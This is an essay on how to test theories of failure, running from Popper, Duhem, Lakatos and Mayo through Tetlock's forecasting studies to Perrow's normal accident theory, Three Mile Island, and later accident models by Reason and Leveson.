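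Popper suspected that the earlier cases were no sounder than this one. Adler had interpreted each of them using his theory and then counted it as evidence for the theory. Popper gives the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior, so the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. On Sigmund Freud's theory, the first man suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation, which means redirecting an impulse towards something worthwhile. Popper could not think of any behaviour that didn't fit both theories.

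Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing close to the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice as much as anyone could derive from older physics. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse and compared their positions with those in photographs taken at night. If the positions had matched, the result would have counted strongly against the theory. Popper concluded that a scientific theory has to forbid some observations. He also held that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a *risky prediction*, one that we would have expected to fail if we had not known the theory.

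Popper thought that untestable theories could still have value. He expected some of Freud's and Adler's ideas to become part of a testable psychology eventually, and he thought that nearly all scientific theories had grown out of myths. He also thought that a testable theory could become untestable. In his view, Marx's early predictions were testable and false, and Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. He proposed that supporters agree beforehand on which observations would refute their theory. Someone who blames misaligned incentives for hospital failures could do this by naming a pattern in the discharge records that would change their mind.

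### Duhem and the damaged mirror

A theory rarely rules out any observation by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that physicists always test a theory together with *auxiliary assumptions*, the extra assumptions needed to derive a prediction from it. If theory T and assumption A together imply that we will observe P, and we don't observe it, we can conclude only that at least one of them is false. A supporter of T can therefore always blame A.

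This happened even with the eclipse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the expeditions to Brazil and the island of Principe each produced a result that supported Einstein, but a second result from Brazil seemed to refute him. The astronomers discarded it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror.

Popper knew that people can rescue a theory from a counterexample by adding an assumption, and he objected to assumptions that nobody could test independently. But some rescues are right. In the nineteenth century, the planet Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune very close to where Le Verrier had calculated. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so Le Verrier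 proposed another unseen planet, later called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, because the error was in Newton's theory. The two rescues looked much the same when Le Verrier proposed them. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, attributes the idea that one counterexample can falsify a theory to the "most naïve reading" of Popper. Astronomers who followed that reading would have given up Newton's theory before it led them to Neptune.

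Theories of failure also need auxiliary assumptions. If early discharges continue after a hospital stops rewarding short stays, a supporter of the proxy explanation can say that the staff had formed a habit. That may be true, so the failed prediction alone doesn't refute the proxy explanation.

### Lakatos on good and bad rescues

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed in 1970 that we should judge a theory by how its supporters change it over time. A *research programme* has a *hard core* of claims that its supporters keep and a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts an unexpected new fact, and empirically progressive if such predictions turn out to be correct. It is *degenerating* if its supporters only adjust it to fit failures they already know about.

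The assumptions behind Neptune and Vulcan both predicted a new planet, but astronomers found only Neptune, so only that assumption was progressive in both ways. Defenders of phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, did worse. When chemists established that some substances gain weight as they burn, the defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, which clashed with everything else they knew about matter.

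The same distinction applies to the hospital. If early discharges continue out of habit, nurses and doctors who arrived after the reward ended should send fewer patients home too early than colleagues who worked under it. If the records confirm this, the proxy explanation has progressed. If they don't, its supporter might suggest that the newcomers copied their colleagues, and later that managers still secretly want short stays. The explanation is then degenerating unless one of these suggestions leads to a successful prediction.

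Lakatos set no deadline for a stagnant theory to start making successful new predictions, which is a weakness. A supporter of almost any such theory can ask for more time by pointing to Wegener's theory of moving continents, which took decades to gain acceptance. Lakatos's distinction between progressive and stagnant theories is more useful for deciding which theory deserves research money this year than for deciding which is true.

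### Mayo's severe tests

Lakatos also doesn't specify how much a single successful prediction supports a theory. According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a theory deserves more credit for passing a test the more likely it would have been to fail if it were false. She calls a test *severe* when a false theory would probably fail it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. Suppose the researchers had checked 200 pairs and counted any correlation that chance would produce only 5% of the time. They should have expected to count about ten even if no experience affected any trait. Someone who then builds a theory on those ten has not tested it severely. People who search accident reports for bad incentives, then for complexity,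 then for weak leadership, run the same risk.

Mayo's idea also helps with Duhem's problem, because we can test auxiliary assumptions severely too. She argues that the astronomers were right to discard the third eclipse result because the claim that the mirror was damaged had itself passed a severe test. The philosopher Robert Hudson disagrees, citing historical evidence that there was reason to doubt the claim. Both accept that the astronomers needed evidence about the mirror itself and could not dismiss a result merely because it contradicted Einstein.

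### A loose theory against a sharp one

Suppose a test has ten possible outcomes. A loose theory gives each of them a probability of 0.1. A sharp theory gives one outcome a probability of 0.8 and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among the other nine, about 0.022 each. If the favoured outcome occurs, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8 to 1 in favour of the sharp theory. If any other outcome occurs, the ratio is 0.1/0.022, or 4.5 to 1 against it. Someone who began with even odds would give the sharp theory a probability of 89% after a hit and 18% after a miss.

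The sharp theory can gain so much support because its prediction was risky. The outcome it favours has only a 10% chance if the loose theory is true, so this is a fairly severe test. Repeating the test helps a great deal in telling the two theories apart. Over five independent tests, four hits and a miss favour the sharp theory by about 910 to 1, while one hit and four misses favour the loose theory by about 51 to 1.

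Neither theory strictly forbids any outcome, so on a literal reading of Popper nothing could refute either. In practice, evidence can still count heavily against the sharp theory. It can also count heavily against the loose one, but only when a rival theory made a sharper prediction that came true. A theory that gives no probabilities beforehand is worse than a loose one. If Adler's supporters say after a crime that his theory made it 80% likely, and would have said the same after a rescue, their probabilities for two incompatible outcomes add up to 160%.

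### Testable against which rival?

The loose theory makes the same predictions as another theory that also gives every outcome a probability of 0.1, but both differ from the sharp theory. Whether a test is useful therefore depends on which theories we compare.

Suppose three engineers disagree about a new dam whose lake will take several years to fill. Ana thinks the dam is sound. Ben thinks more water will seep under it each year and it will burst once the lake is full. Carla also expects more seepage but thinks the dam will hold. Ben and Carla both give a 90% chance that seepage increases in a given year, and Ana gives 10%. If seepage increases three years in a row, and the years are independent, the evidence favours Ben over Ana by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. It favours Carla over Ana by the same ratio and doesn't favour Ben over Carla.

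Now suppose Ana gives up and joins Carla, and they complain that Ben's theory is unfalsifiable because nothing could refute it until the lake is full. Ben can answer that nothing could refute Carla's theory before then either, and that his theory has already passed three tests that Ana's failed. On this view, if two theories make the same predictions, neither side can fault the other's theory for being unfalsifiable. People have the same quarrel over whether arguments that AI will cause human extinction are testable.

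Critics of this answer object that some pairs of claims are not symmetric. A burst tomorrow would refute "the dam will never burst", but no number of quiet years would refute "the dam will burst some day". Ben can remove most of this difference by giving a rate. If he says that a full dam has a 10% chance of bursting each year, the probability of ten quiet years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Carla's theory makes ten quiet years almost certain, so observing them would favour her theory by nearly 3 to 1. If Ben refuses to give any rate or date, the critics' objection to his claim is fair.

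Another objection is that if Ben is 99% sure of a burst because he understands deeply how dams fail, he should be able to predict other things, such as where the water will come out and how fast. If he can't, it is hard to see what justifies the 99%. This objection is stronger than the purely logical one, but it applies equally to Carla if she is 99% sure that the dam will hold. She could also point out that most predicted disasters never happen, which is a reason to give Ben's theory low starting odds. The evidence so far doesn't change those odds.

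The symmetry holds for the evidence both sides have seen, but it doesn't justify either side's confidence. The engineers also differ in that Carla predicted the seepage, while Ana accepted it only after it happened.

### Why prediction may count for more

Philosophers disagree about whether Carla deserves more credit than Ana for holding the same theory. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory can't predict a surprising fact by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that theories proposed before the data usually have other reasons supporting them, and that those reasons explain why they deserve more credit.

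A prediction's novelty probably depends on whether the theory was designed to fit the fact, not on when the fact was discovered. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, but he is usually thought not to have used it to build his theory. Most philosophers now count such a fact as a *novel prediction* and reserve *accommodation* for facts that a theory was designed to fit.

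Patrick Maher illustrates the case for prediction with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person names all 100 results before anyone tosses the coin, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both forecast heads for the 100th toss, but we would trust the second person's forecast far more. Anyone who watched the tosses could recite the results, but the chance of guessing all 99 correctly in advance is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person almost certainly has some reliable method, even if we don't know what it is.

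John Worrall explains the difference by dividing a theory, as Duhem did, into a core claim and more specific claims, which often set numbers that the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. Those bands support a particular wavelength only if we already have reason to believe that light is a wave, and they don't support the wave theory itself, because physicists used them to set the wavelength. If the same wavelength then correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that result supports both the wavelength and the wave theory.

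Worrall's distinction applies well to theories of failure. Suppose the proxy explanation leaves open how large a bonus has to be before wards discharge patients too early, and one hospital's records suggest a threshold of 5% of pay. A supporter who uses those records to set the threshold can't also use them to show that bonuses cause early discharges. But if wards in another hospital start discharging patients too early when their bonus passes 5%, that supports the explanation.

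Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, offer another reason to prefer prediction. Real data contain errors, so a theory that fits them too closely has partly fitted the errors and will predict badly. This is called *overfitting*. One way to guard against it is a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike,

score = log P(data | best version of the model) − k,

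where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a model with two parameters has a log probability of −20 and one with six parameters has −18. The six-parameter model fits better, but it scores −24 against −22, so we should expect the simpler one to predict better. Assuming a different hidden motive for each disaster adds parameters in the same way.

Hitchcock and Sober compare two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory from the first part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we don't know how either of them worked, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

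### When accommodation is just as good

But Hitchcock and Sober think it no longer matters who predicted what once we can see both theories and calculate their scores, or if Penny and Annie propose the same theory. By this reasoning, Ana's new theory of the dam is as good as Carla's, because it is the same theory. Carla's record may still be a reason to ask her, rather than Ana, about the next dam.

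Marc Lange points out that if the 99 tosses in the coin example strictly alternate between tails and heads, the pattern is obvious, so someone who has watched them can forecast the next toss about as credibly as someone who predicted them all.

Some accommodated facts are even conclusive. In Mayo's example, a teacher calculates the average of her class's test scores and announces it. Her claim was bound to fit the scores because she built it from them, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false, so it has passed a severe test. Similarly, an investigator who reads in the maintenance log that a gas alarm was broken needs no novel prediction to establish that fact.

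Overfitting has also become harder to recognise. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts new cases well. This goes against the intuition that simpler models generalise better, so a high parameter count is not always a reliable warning of poor predictions.

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data are less likely to be fraudulent if a scientist designed the hypothesis to fit them, because someone who has already published a prediction has a motive to manipulate the data to match it. Strong opinions can also bias honest people, so a consultant who has warned that a hospital's targets will do harm should let somebody else decide which patients were discharged too early.

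### Tetlock's foxes and hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how well people with one big idea predict events. The summary in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007) describes how political advisers on the left and the right explained away their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union in the 1980s, much as Popper's Marxists had explained away theirs.

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or giving advice on politics and economics. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) report in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* that he had collected 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) gives the number as about 28,000. The larger figure probably counts each probability separately, since a typical question asked for the probabilities of three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or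 gain strength at the next election.

In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins explains how Tetlock scored the answers. *Calibration* measures whether events happen as often as the forecaster predicts, so that those called 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. *Discrimination* measures whether the forecaster gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A forecaster who always answers with the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated but show no discrimination.

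The experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a probability of one third, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Neither years of experience nor working in the relevant field made a noticeable difference, but style of thinking did. Tetlock borrowed the labels *hedgehog* and *fox* from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything, while foxes combine many ideas and sources and doubt all of them a little. Foxes did better on both measures, and hedgehogs did worse than random guessing.

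Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. When events surprised them, they changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that the rules of probability required, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%. If a surprise should have cut someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have lowered it to about 56% and a typical hedgehog only to about 72%.

These results count against confident forecasts from single-cause theories, but they don't refute any particular theory. Tetlock sorted people by how they thought, not by whether their ideas were true. His hedgehogs held conflicting ideologies, so most of their big ideas had to be wrong, but one could still have been right. The study does give us a reason to assign lower starting odds to a political forecast derived from one idea.

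### Criticisms and later tournaments

Collins reports an objection by the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks Tetlock was too hard on the experts. The questions were difficult and the possible answers were all plausible, which made random guessing score better. If Tetlock had also asked easy questions, the experts would have looked better. The undergraduates who took part did indeed do far worse than the experts. But this objection doesn't explain why simple rules beat the experts, or why foxes beat hedgehogs on the same kinds of question.

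The economist John Cochrane's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) argues that a good theory may imply that nobody can forecast an event. If anyone knew that a bank run would happen tomorrow, it would happen today. Cochrane also suggests that hedgehogs are better at conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if a government adopts a certain policy. Gardner and Tetlock reply in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that this claim deserves testing but is very hard to test, because governments rarely adopt exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind. When a forecast fails, the forecaster can say that the condition was never met, which is another instance of Duhem's problem.

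Gardner and Tetlock find another defence more plausible, which is that hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of the correct forecasts of very surprising events. They also raise many false alarms, so whether their forecasts are worth having depends on how much the correct ones help and how much the false alarms harm. Hedgehogs are also more useful in groups. The average of their forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out. Tschoegl, who once forecast the Japanese economy for a bank, says the bank's clients behaved roughly as if they consulted four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic one.

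Foxes' open-mindedness seems to be a disadvantage when they are given a long list of plausible scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them give probabilities for many detailed scenarios with different election results, referendums and economic conditions. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 1, as they should, but those for the scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. Even after they adjusted their figures to add up to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

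In 2011 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began a forecasting tournament between five teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. More than 20,000 volunteers took part in the project, according to a Cato Institute book review. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said the tournament had shown over what time span people can be selected and trained to forecast better. His earlier research had found that hardly anybody did appreciably better than chance on questions about five years ahead, and that those who did could not beat simple extrapolation.

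### An event that would happen only once

Gardner and Tetlock note that weather forecasters, who make explicit predictions and get quick, clear feedback, are among the best-calibrated professionals. Ben has no such feedback about his dam, because it has never been full and can burst only once. The people living below it want to know beforehand whether it will burst, and they can still test his theory indirectly in at least three ways.

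They can begin with Ben's premises. Suppose he argues that seepage will increase (90% likely), that the water will wash soil out of the foundation (80% likely if seepage increases), and that the crew won't be able to lower the lake in time (70% likely if both happen). Multiplying these gives about a 50% chance of a burst by this route. The crew could open the outlets now and measure how fast the lake falls. If the result cut the last figure from 70% to 10%, the chance of a burst by this route would fall to about 7%. The total risk could be higher, because the dam might still burst in some other way.

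Writing out the numbers is important because people judge such chains badly. Gardner and Tetlock mention that forecasters often rate a dam collapse that causes mass drowning in California as more likely than mass drowning in California from any cause. It can't be more likely, because every such collapse is also a case of mass drowning in California.

Intermediate predictions can also help, but only if Ben and Carla disagree about them. More seepage wouldn't favour either theory. But Ben believes water is washing out the foundation, so he should expect it to come out muddy, while Carla should expect it to be clear. If muddy water has a probability of 0.8 on Ben's theory and 0.2 on Carla's, finding it favours Ben's by 4 to 1. They should agree on these probabilities before anyone looks. Otherwise Ben can explain clear water by saying the mud settled on the way, and Carla can blame muddy water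 on rain. For distant risks, Tetlock recommends early-warning indicators of this kind, which forecasters should update every year.

The residents can also check how well the same reasoning has worked elsewhere. Suppose engineers have applied Ben's method to 100 other dams, of which 10 later burst. The method gave a warning for 8 of those 10 and for 9 of the 90 that held. A warning is therefore 80% likely for a dam that will burst and 10% likely for one that won't, a ratio of 8 to 1. Since the starting odds are 1 to 9, a warning raises them to 8 to 9, or about 47%. A supporter who mentioned only the eight successes would make the method sound far more reliable than it is. The record also helps only if the new dam resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when it is twice as high as any of them.

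If the water then comes out muddy, and this evidence is independent of the earlier warning, the odds rise to 32 to 9, or a probability of about 78%. That is probably enough reason to keep the lake low. But if the town does so and the dam stands for another fifty years, its survival won't show that Carla was right, because the event that would have decided between the two theories never happened.

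## Complexity and tight coupling as the cause of accidents

If water washes out the foundation of Ben's dam and the dam bursts, the sociologist Charles Perrow would call it a *component failure accident*, because one part failed and the cause is clear afterwards. His theory of normal accidents concerns a rarer kind, the *system accident*, in which several small failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. Perrow began work on the theory while advising the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and published it in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Unlike most single-cause theories of failure, it attributes accidents to properties that an inspector could look for before anything goes wrong.

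### Two properties of dangerous systems

Perrow explains the two properties, *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*, in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in one stage can show up somewhere unexpected. An assembly line is *linear*, because a failure in the middle will not combine in a surprising way with a failure near the end.

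A system is tightly coupled if its steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes. A university is complex but loosely coupled: if a teacher is ill, someone else can take the class, and a dean can retract a bad decision. Perrow arranged industries in a two-by-two chart, from which these are some examples:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
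|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow expects system accidents to happen mainly in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine, defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators, and tight coupling lets the trouble spread before anyone understands it. He calls such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are common.

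An invented example shows why Perrow doubts that better parts can prevent accidents in complex systems. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts. Each day, every part has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, and one pair of parts in 10,000 would cause an accident if both were faulty. There are 499,500 pairs, so an accident should happen about once in 55 years. If the plant grows to 2,000 parts, the number of pairs roughly quadruples and the interval falls to about 14 years. Halving the fault rate of every part brings it back to about 55 years. Better parts therefore help, but a growing plant needs them just to stay as safe as it was, and adding safety devices also adds parts.

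Perrow concluded that society should abandon some potentially catastrophic systems, scale others back, or redesign them to be more linear and loosely coupled.

### Three Mile Island

The accident began on 28 March 1979 with a fault in equipment that purifies water for the plant's steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The pumps that supplied the generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left two valves closed after a routine test, so no water got through and the generators boiled dry. This takes two or three minutes in this reactor design, compared with 15 or 30 in two others. Such a short time is a good example of tight coupling.

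Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. A lamp in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, because the lamp responded only to the signal telling the valve to close.

More emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. They had learned never to let this tank fill up, because that could cause serious damage, so they cut back the pumps. The level was misleading because steam was forming in the reactor, where they had no instrument to measure the water. About two hours into the accident, a newly arrived colleague worked out what was wrong. By the end, more than half of the core had melted.

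The presidential commission mainly blamed the operators. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow replies that most of their actions were errors only in retrospect. They acted as they had been trained to act, and their instruments contradicted each other. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off. According to Perrow, they could easily have handled any one of the main failures on its own.

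### Organisations that rarely have accidents

In the 1980s, researchers based mainly at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to be exceptions to Perrow's theory. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres handle dangerous, fast-moving work every day with few serious accidents. Researchers who study these *high-reliability organisations* attribute their success to constant training, learning from experience, and making safety a goal at every level.

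Carriers also seem to solve a problem that Perrow thought might be insoluble. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time for discussion, while complexity requires local control because only the people on the spot can make sense of an odd failure. On a carrier, officers usually give the orders, but even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing, and in a crisis people defer to whoever knows most about the problem. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, a 1991 article by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, discusses such organisations.

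Research on high-reliability organisations has a selection problem, because it started from organisations with good records. To learn whether their habits prevent accidents, we would also need to know how often organisations with the same habits fail. Air traffic control may support Perrow, who points out that it became less tightly coupled once controllers could use separation rules and narrow routes. Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the conclusions of high-reliability research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

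The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. Nobody had started a nuclear war by accident, so Sagan considered this a tough test for Perrow's theory. But he found many near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence of a military base and raised the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin then set off the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

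Sammarco (2003), in *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems*, reports that Sagan found strong support for Perrow after expecting the opposite. Somebody stopped every one of these incidents, which a defender of high reliability could cite in reply, but both theories predict some near misses. They disagree more about what happens afterwards. A high-reliability organisation should learn from a near miss, but Sagan found that the military often did not, or drew the wrong lesson.

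Sagan explained this by the limits of human reasoning and by groups that protected their own interests. Perrow welcomed both ideas as extensions of the theory. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins objects that such additions replace the theory rather than expand it. Generals who hide mistakes to protect their careers could do so in a simple organisation too. Sagan's evidence therefore counts against the optimism of high-reliability research more clearly than it supports complexity and coupling as the cause of accidents.

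### How few accidents qualify

Hopkins also argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, and Perrow largely agrees. The best-known technological disasters in the years after Perrow's book appeared were the chemical leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the explosion at Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Perrow classifies none of them as a system accident, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in all four.

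The theory deserves credit for not claiming all four, but this restraint also means that it doesn't explain most disasters. Perrow attributes the failure to prevent preventable accidents to pressure to produce, investigators who have an interest in blaming operators, and companies that leave the public to bear the harm. These causes are distinct from complexity and tight coupling, and they call for different remedies.

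Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, goes further, arguing that even Perrow's main example doesn't qualify, because management failures, particularly failures to pass on information, explain it well. Perrow's own article supplies much of the evidence. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built both reactors, wrote a memo proposing a warning to all similar plants. It moved slowly through the company until a manager, asked about it at the water cooler, said something like "it's okay, no problem". Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at another utility, had described almost exactly how such an accident would unfold. Babcock & Wilcox received his report eleven months before the accident.

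Perrow had already answered this argument in 1981. Plants sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and nobody could tell in advance which one mattered. Some of the company's own experts thought the proposed instructions were dangerous. The company issued them anyway after the accident, and within months they caused trouble at another plant, so the company revised them to be closer to the old ones.

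The last point is strong because it suggests that a prompt warning might not have been enough. Still, Hopkins seems to have the better case. A system accident is supposed to involve interactions that designers could not anticipate, and Michelson had anticipated this one. Perrow can reply that every accident looks predictable afterwards, but then no warning, however specific, could count against the theory. A fairer test would be to give engineers the Davis-Besse report mixed with a random sample of other reports from 1977, without telling them what happened later, and ask which ones needed urgent action. If they consistently picked out Davis-Besse, the failure was one of management.

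### Measuring complexity in refineries

Perrow placed industries on the chart by judgement. The geographer Robert Kates complained in 1986 that without clear criteria for complexity and coupling, the examples seemed "anecdotal, inconsistent, and subjective", and Hopkins made a similar objection.

Frederick Wolf tried to supply such criteria for oil refineries. As Sammarco describes the method, Wolf divided each refinery into processes, listed the points where operators control or monitor something such as flow, pressure or temperature, and counted how many states each of these quantities could be in. The index of complexity is the product of all these numbers,

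C = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₙ,

which is the largest number of states the whole refinery could be in. With ten quantities that can each be low, normal or high, C is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. An eleventh triples it. For coupling, Wolf used the type of process. A refinery that runs continuously counts as tightly coupled, and one that works in batches as less so.

In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), Wolf tested Perrow's theory on 36 refineries operating between 1992 and 1997. Those with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions. Perrow praised the work for both supporting and extending his theory.

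The result is encouraging, but other theories could also explain it. A large refinery will nearly always score as more complex than a small one, because the index grows with every valve and gauge. It also has more pipes that can leak, even if no two failures ever interact. The finding favors Perrow's theory over size as the explanation only if it holds among refineries of similar size. The theory predicts system accidents, whereas Wolf counted releases, fires and explosions, many of which could each have a single cause, such as a corroded pipe. Sammarco adds that the measure of coupling is coarse and that the index applies only to refineries.

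Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the technology. If so, managers who cut spare staff and equipment make a plant more tightly coupled, an explanation that combines parts of Perrow's and Hopkins's.

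*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) tests an earlier step in the theory, that complexity makes systems hard to understand. In the experiment, 32 people operated simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting system, and found the complex versions less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Only five of 15 proposed measures of complexity correlated with these judgements. Accidents weren't possible in the simulation, so the experiment doesn't show whether confusion leads to disasters, but it identifies measures that researchers can use on other software.

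### What the theory rules out

*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a clean record can never rule out a future normal accident. The claim that Ben's dam will burst some day has the same problem, and the solution is again to state a rate. The invented plant, which has an accident every 55 years on average, has about a 48% chance of getting through a 40-year working life without one, so one clean record is only weak evidence against that rate. But if 100 such plants ran for 40 years, we should expect about 73 accidents, and a clean record for all of them would refute the estimate.

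Perrow did once give a figure. In a 1981 article, he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island and predicted about sixteen more within five years. If sixteen is the expected number and the accidents are independent, there is only a 1% chance of seven or fewer, so a count that low would have been strong evidence against his prediction. But the article doesn't define a "near accident", so a supporter and a critic could count the same five years very differently. No American power reactor had another meltdown in the four decades that followed. We would expect that if the industry had improved its training and equipment, though Perrow could say that system accidents rarely end in a meltdown.

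The arrival of the year 2000 was a less formal test of the theory. Many computers stored years as two digits, and people feared that failures would spread from one system to another. Some computers did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow partly credits the repairs made beforehand, but also concedes that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. After that, Perrow considered the theory suitable for single systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, but less suitable for the loose networks that connect them. In Lakatos's terms, this revision would be progressive if it led to a new prediction, such as which kinds of network stop failures from spreading.

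Perrow also warns that investigators who find two conditions after an accident tend to blame them without checking the plants that had both conditions and no accident. The same warning applies to blaming complexity and coupling. If we call a system complex because it had a baffling accident, we make the theory impossible to refute.

The theory has been more useful for design than Hopkins's criticism of its "very limited policy relevance" suggests. In the encyclopedia entry, Perrow recommended separating reactors from their spent-fuel pools, since engineers don't need to put one on top of the other. About ten years later, after the 2011 tsunami, the pools inside the damaged reactor buildings at Fukushima became one of the emergency crews' main worries.

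### Layers of defence and loops of control

Two later models have largely replaced Perrow's in accident investigation. The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Some holes are errors by front-line workers, such as leaving a valve closed. Others, which Reason calls latent conditions, are weaknesses that managers or designers created long before, such as a lamp that doesn't show the valve's real position. An accident happens when holes in every slice line up.

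The Swiss cheese model encourages investigators to look beyond the last person to make a mistake. But it doesn't specify what the slices are, how large the holes are or why they would line up, so almost any accident fits it afterwards. Inspectors could use it to make predictions if they measured the holes before an accident. They would also have to check for common-cause failure, where one condition, such as a staff cut, opens holes in several slices at once.

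Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, considers the Swiss cheese model too simple. Her *Safety III* (2020) groups it with older models that treat an accident as a chain of failures. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, she gives a typical chain: water enters a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and under enough pressure the tank explodes. Such a chain omits the people and rules that were supposed to keep the pressure and corrosion within limits.

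Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control, an idea with roots in cybernetics. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a regulator, has a picture of the process, gives commands and receives feedback. The system is unsafe if a controller fails to give a necessary command, gives a harmful one, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. At Three Mile Island, the lamp and the pressuriser level gave the operators the wrong feedback. They believed that the valve was closed and the reactor was full, so they cut back the pumps too soon. This analysis leads directly to repairs, such as a sensor on the valve itself. Perrow would add that repairs can create new interactions. For example, a company official was reluctant to install a gauge for the water in the core because it would increase other problems.

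Neither model gives the probability of an accident. Leveson's is more useful before an accident, because analysts can use it to ask how each command in a design could become unsafe. Researchers could test whether this helps by giving teams the same design but different methods, then comparing the hazards each team lists with the accidents that later happen.

### Several models for one accident

Underwood and Waterson (2014) applied three models to the 2007 derailment at Grayrigg in England, where a train came off the track at a faulty set of points. They used a model based on Reason's Swiss cheese model, Leveson's model, and AcciMap, which maps causes from the track up to the government. All three led them to look at the whole system and not just at individual errors. Leveson's model reflected systems theory more clearly, while the other two presented the findings more concisely. Underwood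 and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still viable.

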